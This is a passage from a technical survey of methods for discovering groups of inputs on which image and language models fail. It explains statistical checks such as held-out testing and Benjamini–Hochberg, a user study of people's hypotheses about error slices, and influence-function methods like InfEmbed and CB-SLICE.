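A group can match its description and still mislead. In Plumb and colleagues' example, a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, so it makes 100 errors on 1,000 such photographs. A method that searches for errors may return exactly those 100. An engineer who sees only this group could easily conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people, because the group leaves out the 900 photographs it got right.

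*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of error circular analysis, or "double dipping": using the same data to choose a group and to draw conclusions about it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) raises the same objection to slice discovery in general, because the methods look for areas where a model does badly without checking whether those areas contain every example of the concept.

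The remedy, as before, is to test the group's description on new images. Plumb and colleagues did this for tench, a kind of fish. Earlier researchers had found that an ImageNet classifier relied on the hands of people holding the fish, which implies a weakness on tench without people. A two-dimensional map of the embedding suggested a narrower description, so Plumb and colleagues collected 40 new photographs of each of three kinds from Google Images:

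| New photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People holding a tench | 40 of 40 |
| Tench in a net | 39 of 40 |
| Tench underwater | 35 of 40 |

The model did nearly as well on fish in nets as on fish in people's hands, so "without people" was too broad. "Underwater" fits better, but the evidence for it is weak. There is about a 5% chance that two sets of 40 photographs would produce scores as far apart as 35 and 40 even if the setting made no difference. More photographs would settle whether it does.

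### The worst of many groups

Chance alone can produce groups with high error rates, even when nobody uses the errors to choose their members. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of all inputs, and somebody draws 200 random groups of 25. Each group has about a 9.8% chance of containing five or more errors, so about 20 of the 200 will have an error rate of at least 20%. The worst group will probably have seven or more errors, a rate of at least 28%. An engineer who looks only at the top of a ranked list will see the groups whose error rates were raised most by chance.

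Held-out data corrects this because the new inputs weren't used in the ranking. If the engineer tests those 20 groups on 25 new inputs each, about two will again show at least 20% errors. With 100 new inputs each, probably none will, while a group with a true error rate of 30% would still show at least 20% errors about 99% of the time. As with Domino's groups, though, the engineer must assign the new inputs to groups without using the model's errors.

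She can also demand stronger evidence when she tests more groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts with a p-value for each group, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the r-th with a limit of q × r / L, where L is the number of groups and q is the share of false findings she will tolerate. With 200 groups and q = 10%, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value and 0.001 for the next. The procedure finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, then keeps that group and every group before it.

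Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, propose this procedure for flagging groups of people on whom a model does badly. With q at 10%, they expect about 90% of the flagged groups to have a real disparity. Statisticians call the expected share of false findings the false discovery rate, but SpotCheck uses that name for the share of groups that fail to match a planted weakness. The correction doesn't solve the zebra problem, because ordinary p-values are valid only if the errors used to test the groups weren't also used to form them.

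In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show how much a promising pattern can shrink on new data. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, on 115 questions about long documents, and compared its error rates on questions with and without each of 34 properties listed in advance. In the discovery part of the data, error rates differed by at least 10 percentage points for 20 of the properties. They then shuffled the properties among the questions to see what differences chance would produce, and only one of the 20 stood out from chance. Questions on texts with many named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest, but the difference was 5 points on held-out questions.

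The estimated effect of a real weakness can also shrink on held-out data. In a separate test, the model had to find codes by looking them up in linked tables, and some questions were designed to require more lookups than others. The extra lookups raised its error rate by 67 points in the discovery data and 48 points in the held-out data. The first estimate was probably too high, but the weakness was clearly real.

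A held-out test doesn't remove every false finding. Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors, which destroys any real pattern. On the questions about long documents, their discovery step still reported at least one pattern in 23% of the trials. Requiring a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on held-out data reduced this to 8.5%. With Benjamini–Hochberg as the first step, the rate was 4.6% before the held-out test and 1.4% after it.

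Setting data aside also makes real weaknesses harder to detect. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) describes data splitting as needing no assumptions but possibly reducing power, the chance of detecting a real effect. In simulations with 80 examples for discovery and 80 for checking, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a true difference of 15 points only 9% of the time. They reached an 80% confirmation rate only when the true difference was about 36 points. A failed check on a small sample is therefore poor evidence that the model has no weakness there.

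### Do planted weaknesses resemble natural ones?

SpotCheck plants extreme weaknesses. The networks fail on nearly every affected picture, whereas a real detector that does worse in snow may still find most snowy stop signs. Plumb and colleagues tried gentler methods in 50 other setups. The networks learned all the intended weaknesses in 36 setups when half of the labels in each planted combination were wrong, but in only five when 30% were wrong. Leaving the combinations out of the training data never worked, because the networks recognised squares in them anyway. Yet leaving them out most resembles a shortage of snowy photographs, a common explanation for real weaknesses.

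Wrong labels may also favour certain methods. A network has to recognise the combination of an orange, striped square and a speckled background to get those pictures wrong and other squares right. Its embedding is then likely to keep those pictures together, which helps PlaneSpot and Spotlight. But a model that fails because it never learned to detect a property may not separate the affected images from the rest.

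The ranking of methods does change with the test. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, ran four methods on 886 publicly available setups from the *Domino* benchmark. Their own method, MCSD, looks for a group in which the model's errors are large and many members are close neighbours in an embedding. The table gives precision-at-10 for each kind of planted slice:

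| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

PlaneSpot, which had the highest discovery rates in Plumb and colleagues' tests, came last here. The two studies used different scores and different weaknesses, and it's unclear which difference mattered more. In both studies, the researchers' own method came first. An engineer choosing a method should rely more on a comparison that uses data and weaknesses like those of her own model than on either ranking.

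Natural weaknesses can also have less distinct boundaries. Plumb and colleagues could see most of the weaknesses reported in earlier studies on maps for ordinary models, but many had shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return. A model that recognised baseball gloves was less confident when the glove was not on a baseball field, and its confidence fell gradually across the map towards those images. Photographs of frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster.

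*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) therefore tests discovery methods on medical images in two stages. It first adds artificial marks to create subgroups with known performance, then applies the methods to real data. The second stage is more realistic, but the true subgroups are unknown, so the results can't be checked against them.

To test methods without such a list, Plumb and colleagues suggest showing the groups to people, asking them to describe where the model fails, and measuring the model's accuracy on new images that fit each description. Johnson and colleagues, largely the same team, later ran such a study.

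## Fifteen people and forty slices: do the groups lead to correct conclusions?

In 2023, Johnson and colleagues asked 15 people to look at groups of a model's errors and say where the model fails, then checked whether their answers were right. Most earlier studies did not check this. Researchers often described the top few images in each group themselves, and some treated a description that fit most of the images as evidence that the method worked. One study asked data scientists in industry to hypothesize where a model fails but did not test their hypotheses.

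Johnson and colleagues trained a standard image network to recognise which objects appear in COCO photographs. They didn't plant any weaknesses in it, so the study avoids one of the doubts about SpotCheck, whose networks fail in extreme and artificial ways.

### What the participants saw

The study used five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Every photograph contained the object, so an error always meant the model had missed it. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four slices per object, for a total of 40. Another 20 slices came from a baseline that picked missed objects at random, to imitate an engineer who reads through errors in no particular order.

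Each participant described 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source they came from. Three people saw each slice, giving 180 hypotheses. Participants first saw 40 random photographs of the object and the model's overall accuracy on it. For each slice, they then saw the top 20 images, with a red border around each miss. They wrote a description of the group of images on which they thought the model did badly, selected the images that fit it, and rated how difficult the slice was to describe.

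The description had to name a single group. If 15 images showed tennis rackets with dogs and five showed tennis rackets with people, the right answer was "tennis rackets with dogs". Johnson and colleagues added this rule after a pilot study in which people often joined two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The rule makes a hypothesis easier to test. But Plumb and colleagues found that discovery methods often merge two weaknesses into one group, and a participant who noticed both could report only one.

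### How the researchers checked 180 hypotheses

The researchers estimated the performance gap for each hypothesis in four steps:

1. Use CLIP, the model that gives images and text comparable embeddings, to rank all photographs of the object by their similarity to the description.
2. Look through the 80 closest and keep up to 40 that really fit.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to a plain prompt such as "a photo of a giraffe".
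4. Count the hypothesis as correct if the gap is more than 20 percentage points.

They wrote rules for deciding whether an image fit a description. For "people feeding a giraffe", the image had to show at least one person, and either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have food in its mouth. The rules had to agree with the images the participant had selected. The people applying the rules did not know which algorithm had produced the slice or how many of the selected images the model had missed.

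The third step uses a sample of the object's photographs because CLIP tends to return clear, prominent views, which are usually easier for the model. The difference was large for some objects:

| Object | Accuracy on the 100 closest photographs | Accuracy on all photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 88% | 76% |
| Train | 81% | 73% |
| Giraffe | 98% | 83% |
| Skis | 62% | 74% |
| Broccoli | 88% | 58% |

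The choice of comparison can decide whether a hypothesis counts as correct. If the model recognised 60% of the broccoli in a participant's group, it would score 28 points lower than on the closest photographs, so the hypothesis would count as correct. But that 60% would be slightly better than the model's average across all photographs of broccoli.

The estimate is also noisy, because the researchers accepted samples as small as 15 images. Suppose the model's accuracy is 88% on the object and 78% on the group, a true gap of 10 points. A sample of 15 would show a gap of more than 20 points about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for a sample of 40.

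### How many hypotheses were correct

The researchers found at least 15 matching images for 135 of the 180 hypotheses, and 69 of these (51%) were correct. They had predicted that slices from the algorithms would produce more correct hypotheses than random errors. The table gives the results for the main check and for two variations. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard errors:

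| Source of the slice | Main check | Compared with all photographs of the object | Different search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% (22–48%) | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% (33–64%) | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 72% (59–86%) | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% (43–60%) | 37% | 68% |

Domino's lead over random errors is 37 points, with an interval of roughly 18 to 56, and is statistically significant in all three versions (p = 0.0007 in the main check). PlaneSpot's lead of 14 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The prediction therefore held for only one of the two algorithms. Changing the 20-point threshold made little difference. Domino's lead was significant at every threshold from 10 to 40 points, while PlaneSpot's was significant only at 30.

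These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume that every hypothesis is independent evidence. Each person wrote 12 hypotheses, and three people described each slice. When all three write the same thing about a slice, the study effectively counts one result three times.

The 45 unchecked hypotheses could also affect the comparison, because most of them came from the algorithms' slices. Judging by the percentages, about 16 of the 60 Domino hypotheses went unchecked, compared with nine of the 60 for random errors. Even if all 16 were wrong and all nine were right, Domino would still lead random errors by 53% to 45%. PlaneSpot would not keep its lead under the same assumption.

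The last column shows how much the choice of search method can affect the result. An ordinary search for giraffes with zebras may return photographs with very prominent giraffes and no zebras. The alternative method ranks images by how much better they fit the full description than the plain prompt "a photo of a giraffe". In a small test with five descriptions, 75% of the images it returned fit the description, compared with 48% for the ordinary search. But among the images that fit, the model was right on 30% of those from the alternative method and 47% of those from the ordinary search. This 17-point difference is almost as large as the threshold for calling a hypothesis correct.

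The study gives good evidence for the order of the three sources, which was the same in every version, but only a rough idea of how often people are right. People who looked at random errors were still right 35% of the time in the main check, so simply reading the misses can work, as it did for the radiologist who noticed the absence of chest drains.

The check may have favoured Domino, although all four researchers had helped develop PlaneSpot and had no obvious reason to want that result. Domino forms its groups in CLIP's embedding, and the researchers used CLIP to find the test images. They call these images new, but by their own definitions the images come from the same set of photographs that the algorithms had searched. If the search returned some of a slice's own images, which the algorithm had selected partly for their errors, those images would exaggerate the gap. This could happen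 more often with Domino, since a CLIP search would tend to return images that CLIP places together.

### Why an easy description can be wrong

Johnson and colleagues also correctly predicted that participants would find the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and would match more images to their descriptions. In comparisons between one rating of a Domino slice and one of a random set of errors, the Domino slice had the easier rating about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. For PlaneSpot, the figure was 74%. On average, participants matched 12.9 of the 20 images to their description for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors.

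Surprisingly, people could find one description that fit nearly half of a random set of errors, so finding a shared property in a group is weak evidence that an algorithm has discovered anything. The two algorithms did equally well on both measures, although 72% of Domino's hypotheses were correct, compared with 49% of PlaneSpot's. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it fits the study's central finding.

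The study measured a slice's coherence as the number of its images that matched a participant's description. Within the algorithms' slices, the number of matches had almost no correlation with whether a hypothesis was correct (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.60) or with the size of the performance gap (0.08, p = 0.47). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues had predicted that the number of matches would not distinguish correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. Researchers had often assumed that if most images in a slice fit one description, the model does badly on whatever the description names.

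Johnson and colleagues describe the same problem as in the zebra example, where a slice may show almost only the model's errors on a group. Suppose the model recognises giraffes behind fences as often as other giraffes. A slice may still contain 20 that it missed, and anyone who sees them will confidently write "giraffes behind fences". The description fits every image, even though there is no performance gap between these giraffes and others.

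Vague descriptions could weaken the relationship too. "Giraffes outdoors" might fit all 20 images, but it also fits almost every other giraffe photograph, so the model can't do much worse on that group than on the whole class. A more specific description might match only 12 images but identify a real weakness. The study's measure of coherence can't distinguish a group of closely similar images from one that merely fits a vague description.

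The result doesn't prove that coherence is irrelevant. With about 85 hypotheses, the data are compatible with a true correlation of up to nearly 0.3, which would be weak but not negligible. Coherence also helps people write a testable hypothesis, which is hard to do for a completely incoherent slice, so it's reasonable for Yu and colleagues to ask for slices that are "as coherent as possible for convenience of interpretation". But an engineer shouldn't use coherence to decide which hypotheses to believe.

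### Three readers of the same slice

The remaining prediction was that different people would write different hypotheses about the same slice. Two annotators compared the descriptions and marked those that named the same group of images. "Black-and-white photos of giraffes" and "giraffes in greyscale" counted as the same, for example. The results for the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot were:

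| Agreement among the three participants | Slices |
|---|---|
| All three described the same group | 10 (25%) |
| Two agreed and one differed | 18 (45%) |
| All three described different groups | 12 (30%) |

For one PlaneSpot slice, all three participants wrote some version of "broccoli on pizza". For another, all three descriptions differed. The pilot answer about giraffes suggests how this can happen. If a slice contains both silhouetted giraffes and giraffes beside striped animals, one person might write "silhouetted giraffes" and another "giraffes with zebras". Both would have followed the instructions, and both could be right about the model.

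Two people who described the same slice gave matching descriptions 40% of the time. This figure depends on a generous rule, because the researchers counted two descriptions as matching if either annotator thought so. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs that at least one of them marked as matching. Requiring both to agree would reduce the rate to 22%.

But different descriptions don't always conflict. The annotators' instructions treated "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as different, since a child in the second group might not be eating. An engineer given both would probably start by collecting similar pictures. The study did not measure how much the groups overlapped, so we can't tell how many of the disagreements would lead to different decisions.

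Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use the disagreement by discussing several candidate hypotheses for each slice. This seems sensible as long as the team then tests them. Three people who agree on a description have only shown that it is easy to see in the 20 images, and those images may be an unrepresentative sample.

### Letting people test their own ideas

Participants worked from a fixed grid of 20 images and couldn't search for others. Several wanted to see how the model did on more examples, and one wanted to retrieve other photographs to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". The researchers recommend tools that let people do this immediately and that also show examples contradicting the hypothesis, because most tools retrieve examples similar to those that support it. For "giraffes behind fences", the tool would show fenced giraffes that the model had recognised.

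*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) offers some support for this advice from another field. Participants tried to work out what triggered a certain behaviour in a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns how to act from rewards. One group could request video clips that matched a query, while the other saw a fixed set of automatically chosen clips. People who saw the fixed clips thought of the correct trigger more often at first, but three of the five who did then dropped it for a more general answer that was only partly right. In the group that could request clips, four of the five who found the correct trigger confirmed and submitted it. These numbers are too small for a reliable comparison, and the study was about explaining behaviour in general, not failures. Still, it suggests that people can lose a correct idea if they have no way to check it.

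Data scientists also seem to use such checks when they have them. In *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) watched 13 experienced data scientists use a tool that searches tables of data for unusual subgroups and describes each by a rule. The participants often edited the rules to see how much each condition contributed to a subgroup's difference from the average. For "giraffes behind fences at dusk", that would mean measuring the model separately on giraffes behind fences and on giraffes at dusk. A think-aloud study like this is good for learning how people work, but it doesn't measure how often their conclusions are right.

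Some newer tools include part of the check. SemSlicer, which *What Is Wrong with My Model?* introduced in 2024, tries to find all examples that fit a description, instead of only those the model got wrong. It starts from a hypothesis someone already has, so it complements Domino and PlaneSpot. Zhang and colleagues have built an interactive version of GH-ESD in which people develop hypotheses in a chat window, browse the images beside it, and submit the most promising hypotheses for statistical testing. This is close to what Johnson and colleagues asked for, though building it doesn't show that its users reach correct conclusions more often.

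Other evaluations still rely on opinion. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with its predecessor and choose which they preferred for coherence, coverage of attributes, insight and overall experience. "Insight" included whether a slice matched the participants' expectations of where the model would fail. A false hypothesis can easily match those expectations, as the snow in the stop-sign example would for most engineers. "Insight" also included whether adding images from the slice might improve the model. Retraining is a better way to test that, and Chen and colleagues did so in their main experiments.

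Johnson and colleagues did not test whether a correct hypothesis leads to a successful repair. Even a correct hypothesis doesn't explain why the model fails. If a model does badly on broccoli on pizza, the pieces may be too small, melted cheese may cover them, or the training data may contain too few pizzas with broccoli. The performance gap would look the same in each case, but each cause might need a different repair. The participants were also computer science students looking at everyday photographs. A radiologist reading X-rays might notice properties that students would miss, or might have stronger expectations about where the model would fail.

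## InfEmbed and CB-SLICE: grouping errors by their cause

A model may fail on photographs that fit one description, such as broccoli on pizza, for different reasons that need different fixes. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) therefore define a coherent slice as one whose errors are "wrong for the same reason", which is stricter than requiring a shared visible property.

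Their example is a model that detects hip fractures, trained at one hospital and used at another. Some of its errors might occur because it relies on a pattern that the first hospital's scanner left in the images, and others because the two hospitals treat different kinds of patients. Hospitals usually don't record the scanner pattern, and a person may not be able to see it, so sorting the X-rays by tags or appearance could easily mix the two kinds of error.

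Grouping errors by cause requires a definition of "cause" that a program can compute. InfEmbed, developed by Wang and colleagues, traces each error to the training examples that made it more likely. CB-SLICE (2026) traces errors to intermediate predictions inside the model, so it works only on models that make them.

### Estimating the effect of one training example

A model's loss on an input measures how wrong its prediction is, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss small. To test whether a training example contributed to an error, an engineer could remove the example, retrain the model and check whether the loss on the misclassified input falls. Testing each of 50,000 training examples this way would take 50,000 training runs. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to estimate the result for modern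 models without retraining. They adapted influence functions, which statisticians had developed decades earlier.

For a training example z and a test input t, the influence is:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

It estimates how the loss on t would change if z had slightly more weight in training. A positive value means that z is harmful, because more weight on z would raise the loss on t. From right to left, the factors are:

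- ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training example, a list of how quickly the loss on z changes with each parameter. Examples that the model fits badly tend to have large gradients and therefore more influence.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. If the other training examples hold a parameter firmly in place, extra weight on z hardly moves it. If they don't, z can move it a lot.
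- ∇L(t) is the gradient for the test input. It converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on t.

Removing z, one of the n examples, changes its weight by −1/n, so the loss on t changes by about −I(z, t)/n.

Suppose a model predicts the same waiting time for every patient at a clinic, and its loss is half the squared error. It learned from 100 patients who waited 3 hours on average, so it always predicts 3. A new patient waits 1 hour, which gives a loss of 2 and a gradient of 3 − 1 = 2. One of the training patients waited 13 hours, so his gradient is 3 − 13 = −10. The Hessian is 1 in this model, so his influence is −2 × 1 × (−10) = 20, and removing him should lower the new patient's loss by about 20/100, or 0.2. Retraining on the other 99 patients lowers it by 0.197.

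The Hessian matters because similarity alone predicts influence poorly. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹ in the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, but including it showed that many of them were harmful.

Koh and Liang also used influence to debug a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, which left four children, three of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its parameters didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had more weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. But the four children left in the training data each had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction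 for one misclassified child as the next most influential patients.

### From one error to groups of errors

InfEmbed extends this idea to a whole test set. It considers the influence of every training example on each test input, and treats two errors as having the same cause if their lists of influences are similar. Wang and colleagues leave out the minus sign in the formula, so in their work a *negative* influence means the training example is harmful.

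These lists would be very long, with more than a million entries for ImageNet. InfEmbed therefore represents each input by an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers. Multiplying the matching entries of a training vector and a test vector, then adding up the products, gives the approximate influence. To build these vectors, InfEmbed approximates H⁻¹ by a product of three much smaller matrices, Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, and sets:

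μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) · Mᵀ · ∇L(z)

Suppose that training picture A has the embedding (2, 0), training picture B has (0, 3), and the detector misses three stop signs:

| Missed sign | Embedding | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1.2, 0.1) | −2.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | (0.1, −1) | 0.2 | −3 |

K-means with two groups would put signs 1 and 2 together because A harmed both, even if sign 1 looked more like sign 3. Wang and colleagues prove that inputs with nearby embeddings also have similar lists of influences. InfEmbed can then identify the training examples that harm a group most, called the group's opponents. It adds up the embeddings of the group's members and picks the training examples whose vectors have the most negative dot products with the sum. For signs 1 and 2, the sum is (−2.2, 0.1). Its dot product is −4.4 with A and 0.3 with B, so A is the opponent.

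In a second version, InfEmbed-Rule, the engineer doesn't have to choose the number of groups. She sets a minimum size and a maximum accuracy for a group, such as 25 inputs and 40%, and the program keeps splitting groups until they meet both limits or become too small.

InfEmbed also takes account of the *kind* of error. If only the model's last layer counts and we ignore the Hessian, the similarity of two inputs is:

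(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

x is the model's internal representation of an input, y is the correct answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of two collapsed lungs only a 10% probability of being collapsed. Both have y − p = (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. If the model gives a healthy lung a 90% probability of being collapsed, its y − p is (−0.9, 0.9), and pairing it with one of the missed lungs makes the first factor −1.62. InfEmbed will therefore tend to separate misses from false alarms, even when the X-rays look alike. InfEmbed has no equivalent of the weight γ, which Domino needs to balance resemblance against error.

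### When the groups are just types of confusion

This property can also make a simple result look like a discovery. Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a language model that sorted 7,600 news articles into four topics and made 475 errors. Nine of the 25 groups had accuracy of 10% or less and together contained 92% of the errors. In one group, the model labelled all 45 business articles "world". These included stories about a British grocer, a Nigerian claim against Shell and cocoa farmers in the Ivory Coast, so Wang and colleagues suggest the model may label any text with a country name "world".

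But only about 49 of the 475 errors were business articles labelled "world", so the group contains nearly all of them. An engineer could have produced almost the same group by filtering the errors by correct and predicted topic. The six most common confusions make up about 90% of the errors, nearly as many as InfEmbed's nine groups contain. Wang and colleagues did not compare InfEmbed with this simple method, although the method had outperformed Domino on one kind of slice in Domino's own tests. The idea about country names is also untested, though it would be easy to check by replacing the names and running the model again.

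In another large group, the model labelled science and technology articles "business". Many were about companies such as Google and Intel, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the original labels were wrong. If so, the errors do share a cause, but it lies in the data rather than the model.

InfEmbed can also group errors that a confusion matrix would separate. On ImageNet, it grouped misclassified vine snakes with misclassified analog clocks. The group's main opponents all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. But Wang and colleagues looked for opponents among the test images to simplify the search. The model wasn't trained on those images, so they couldn't have caused the errors, although they can suggest a cause.

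### Two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on the 1,235 models from the *Domino* experiments. The table gives precision-at-10 for each kind of planted slice:

| Data | Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
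| Brain recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons, with the largest gains on rare slices. It uses only the model's own gradients, so it also works on the brain recordings without a separately trained embedding.

Wang and colleagues also report that InfEmbed had better coherence on 1,219 of the models. This adds little, because their coherence score measures how close a group's members are in the influence embedding, and InfEmbed's k-means step is designed to improve that closeness. A fair comparison would need a measure of shared cause that neither method optimises.

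On SpotCheck, InfEmbed discovered 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot. Wang and colleagues call this an improvement, but 15% of InfEmbed's groups were false discoveries, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's. If their figures in brackets are standard errors, the six-point lead in the discovery rate could easily be due to chance. They also varied only four properties of the pictures, whereas Plumb and colleagues varied six to eight. Their figures for Domino, Spotlight and Barlow are identical to those from the original tests, so these three methods may have been tested on harder pictures than InfEmbed. Replacing k-means with either of two other clustering algorithms made little difference, giving discovery rates of 89% and 92%.

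### Bone X-rays with a planted mark

One of the debugging cases is closer to a search for a cause, because Wang and colleagues planted the cause themselves. They trained networks on 12,282 hand X-rays to sort them into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty class, using a different mark for each network. They left the test images unchanged, so the networks could not rely on the mark there and were likely to misclassify children in mid-puberty.

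InfEmbed-Rule searched for groups of at least 25 test images with at most 40% accuracy. It found two for each network, and the less accurate group consisted mainly of images of children in mid-puberty. About 80% of that group's 50 strongest opponents were training images with the mark. Results were similar for all three marks, including blur, which the heatmaps in Adebayo and colleagues' study hardly revealed.

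An engineer who didn't know about the mark would find it strange that training images were harmful to test images of the same class, since they usually help. If she looked at the opponents, she would probably notice a tag in most of them, though she might overlook a blur. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to work out which feature of the opponents is responsible.

Every mid-puberty training image had the mark, so we can't tell from the 80% whether the mark or the class made an image an opponent. A comparison network trained on unmarked images would strengthen the result by showing how many opponents come from the mid-puberty class without the mark. Marking only half of the mid-puberty images would separate the effect of the mark from that of the class.

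InfEmbed succeeded partly because the test images lacked the mark. If they had carried it too, the networks would probably have got most of them right, as with the tagged horses, leaving few errors to group. Wang and colleagues list as a major limitation that the test data must contain the kind of error one is looking for.

### Are influence estimates reliable?

The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that the parameters are at it. Neither is true of most neural networks. Koh and Liang tested a small network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, and the estimates still agreed well with retraining (a correlation of 0.86). Larger networks are a different matter, as Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found. They took the test image with the highest loss, removed each of its 40 most influential training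 images in turn, and continued training without it. The table shows how well the estimates ranked the effects, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship:

| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On ImageNet, the correlations for ResNet-50 were below 0.15. This is a serious problem for InfEmbed, because Wang and colleagues used ResNet-18 on ImageNet and ResNet-50 on the bone X-rays. As further approximations, InfEmbed often uses the gradients of only a few layers, and its version of H⁻¹ keeps only the 100 directions in which the loss curves most sharply. A training example can move the parameters least in those directions, so dropping the others may leave out some of the strongest influences.

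The objection has several partial answers. Each figure in the table comes from a single test image, and the results varied a lot with the training settings. Without a commonly used penalty on large parameters, the figure for ResNet-18 rose from 0.42 to 0.69 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.26 to 0.11 on the digits. The estimates were generally better for images with a high loss than for typical ones, which suits a method for studying errors. On CIFAR-10, the figure for ResNet-50 was only 0.09 on an image with a median loss.

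The retraining results used to check influence estimates may be unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model a little longer on *all* the images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Changes like this can easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million, so they suggest measuring the effect of removing a group of images instead. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) write in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the reason for the fragility remains unclear, and they re-examine how researchers validate the estimates.

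InfEmbed's groups could be useful even if the individual influences are inaccurate. K-means can group errors by cause as long as errors with a common cause have similar embeddings, and the benchmark results suggest that they often do. The claim that certain training images *caused* the errors needs more evidence. An engineer could test it by removing a group's opponents, retraining the model and checking whether it makes fewer errors on new inputs like those in the group than a model retrained after removing the same number of random images. Wang and colleagues did not run this test.

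### CB-SLICE: tracing errors to named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two stages. The first estimates the probability of each named concept in a list, such as "black bill" or "medium size" for a photograph of a bird. The second uses only those concepts to predict the label, such as "waterbird". A person can change a concept by hand and see how the label changes. Researchers call this an intervention. *CB-SLICE* uses interventions to group the model's errors in three steps.

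The first step selects the concepts that most affect the label. For each misclassified input and each concept, it sets the concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how far the predicted probabilities of the labels move. It weights the two results by the model's own probabilities for the concept:

T = (1 − c) · D(absent) + c · D(present)

Here c is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the model gives a bird a 70% probability of being a waterbird and a 60% probability of being medium-sized. Setting "medium size" to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 20% (D = 0.53), and setting it to present raises it to 90% (D = 0.12). The score is 0.4 × 0.53 + 0.6 × 0.12, or about 0.28. If changing "black bill" moved the waterbird probability only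 to 68% or 71%, its score would be about 0.0005. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

The formula doesn't use the concept's correct value. If the model is wrongly 99% sure that a bird is medium-sized, the effect of correcting that mistake gets a weight of only 1%. The score may therefore favour concepts the model is unsure about over those it is confidently wrong about, even though a model can easily be confident when it makes a systematic error.

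The second step groups the misclassified inputs with a Gaussian mixture, using the model's confidence in each selected concept. Two extra terms favor groups whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. For example, a group might contain small birds that the model predicted to be medium-sized.

In the third step, CB-SLICE describes each group. It changes one concept at a time and measures how much this affects an input's probability of belonging to the group. The concepts with the largest effects become the description, which also records whether the model predicted each one as present and whether that prediction was correct.

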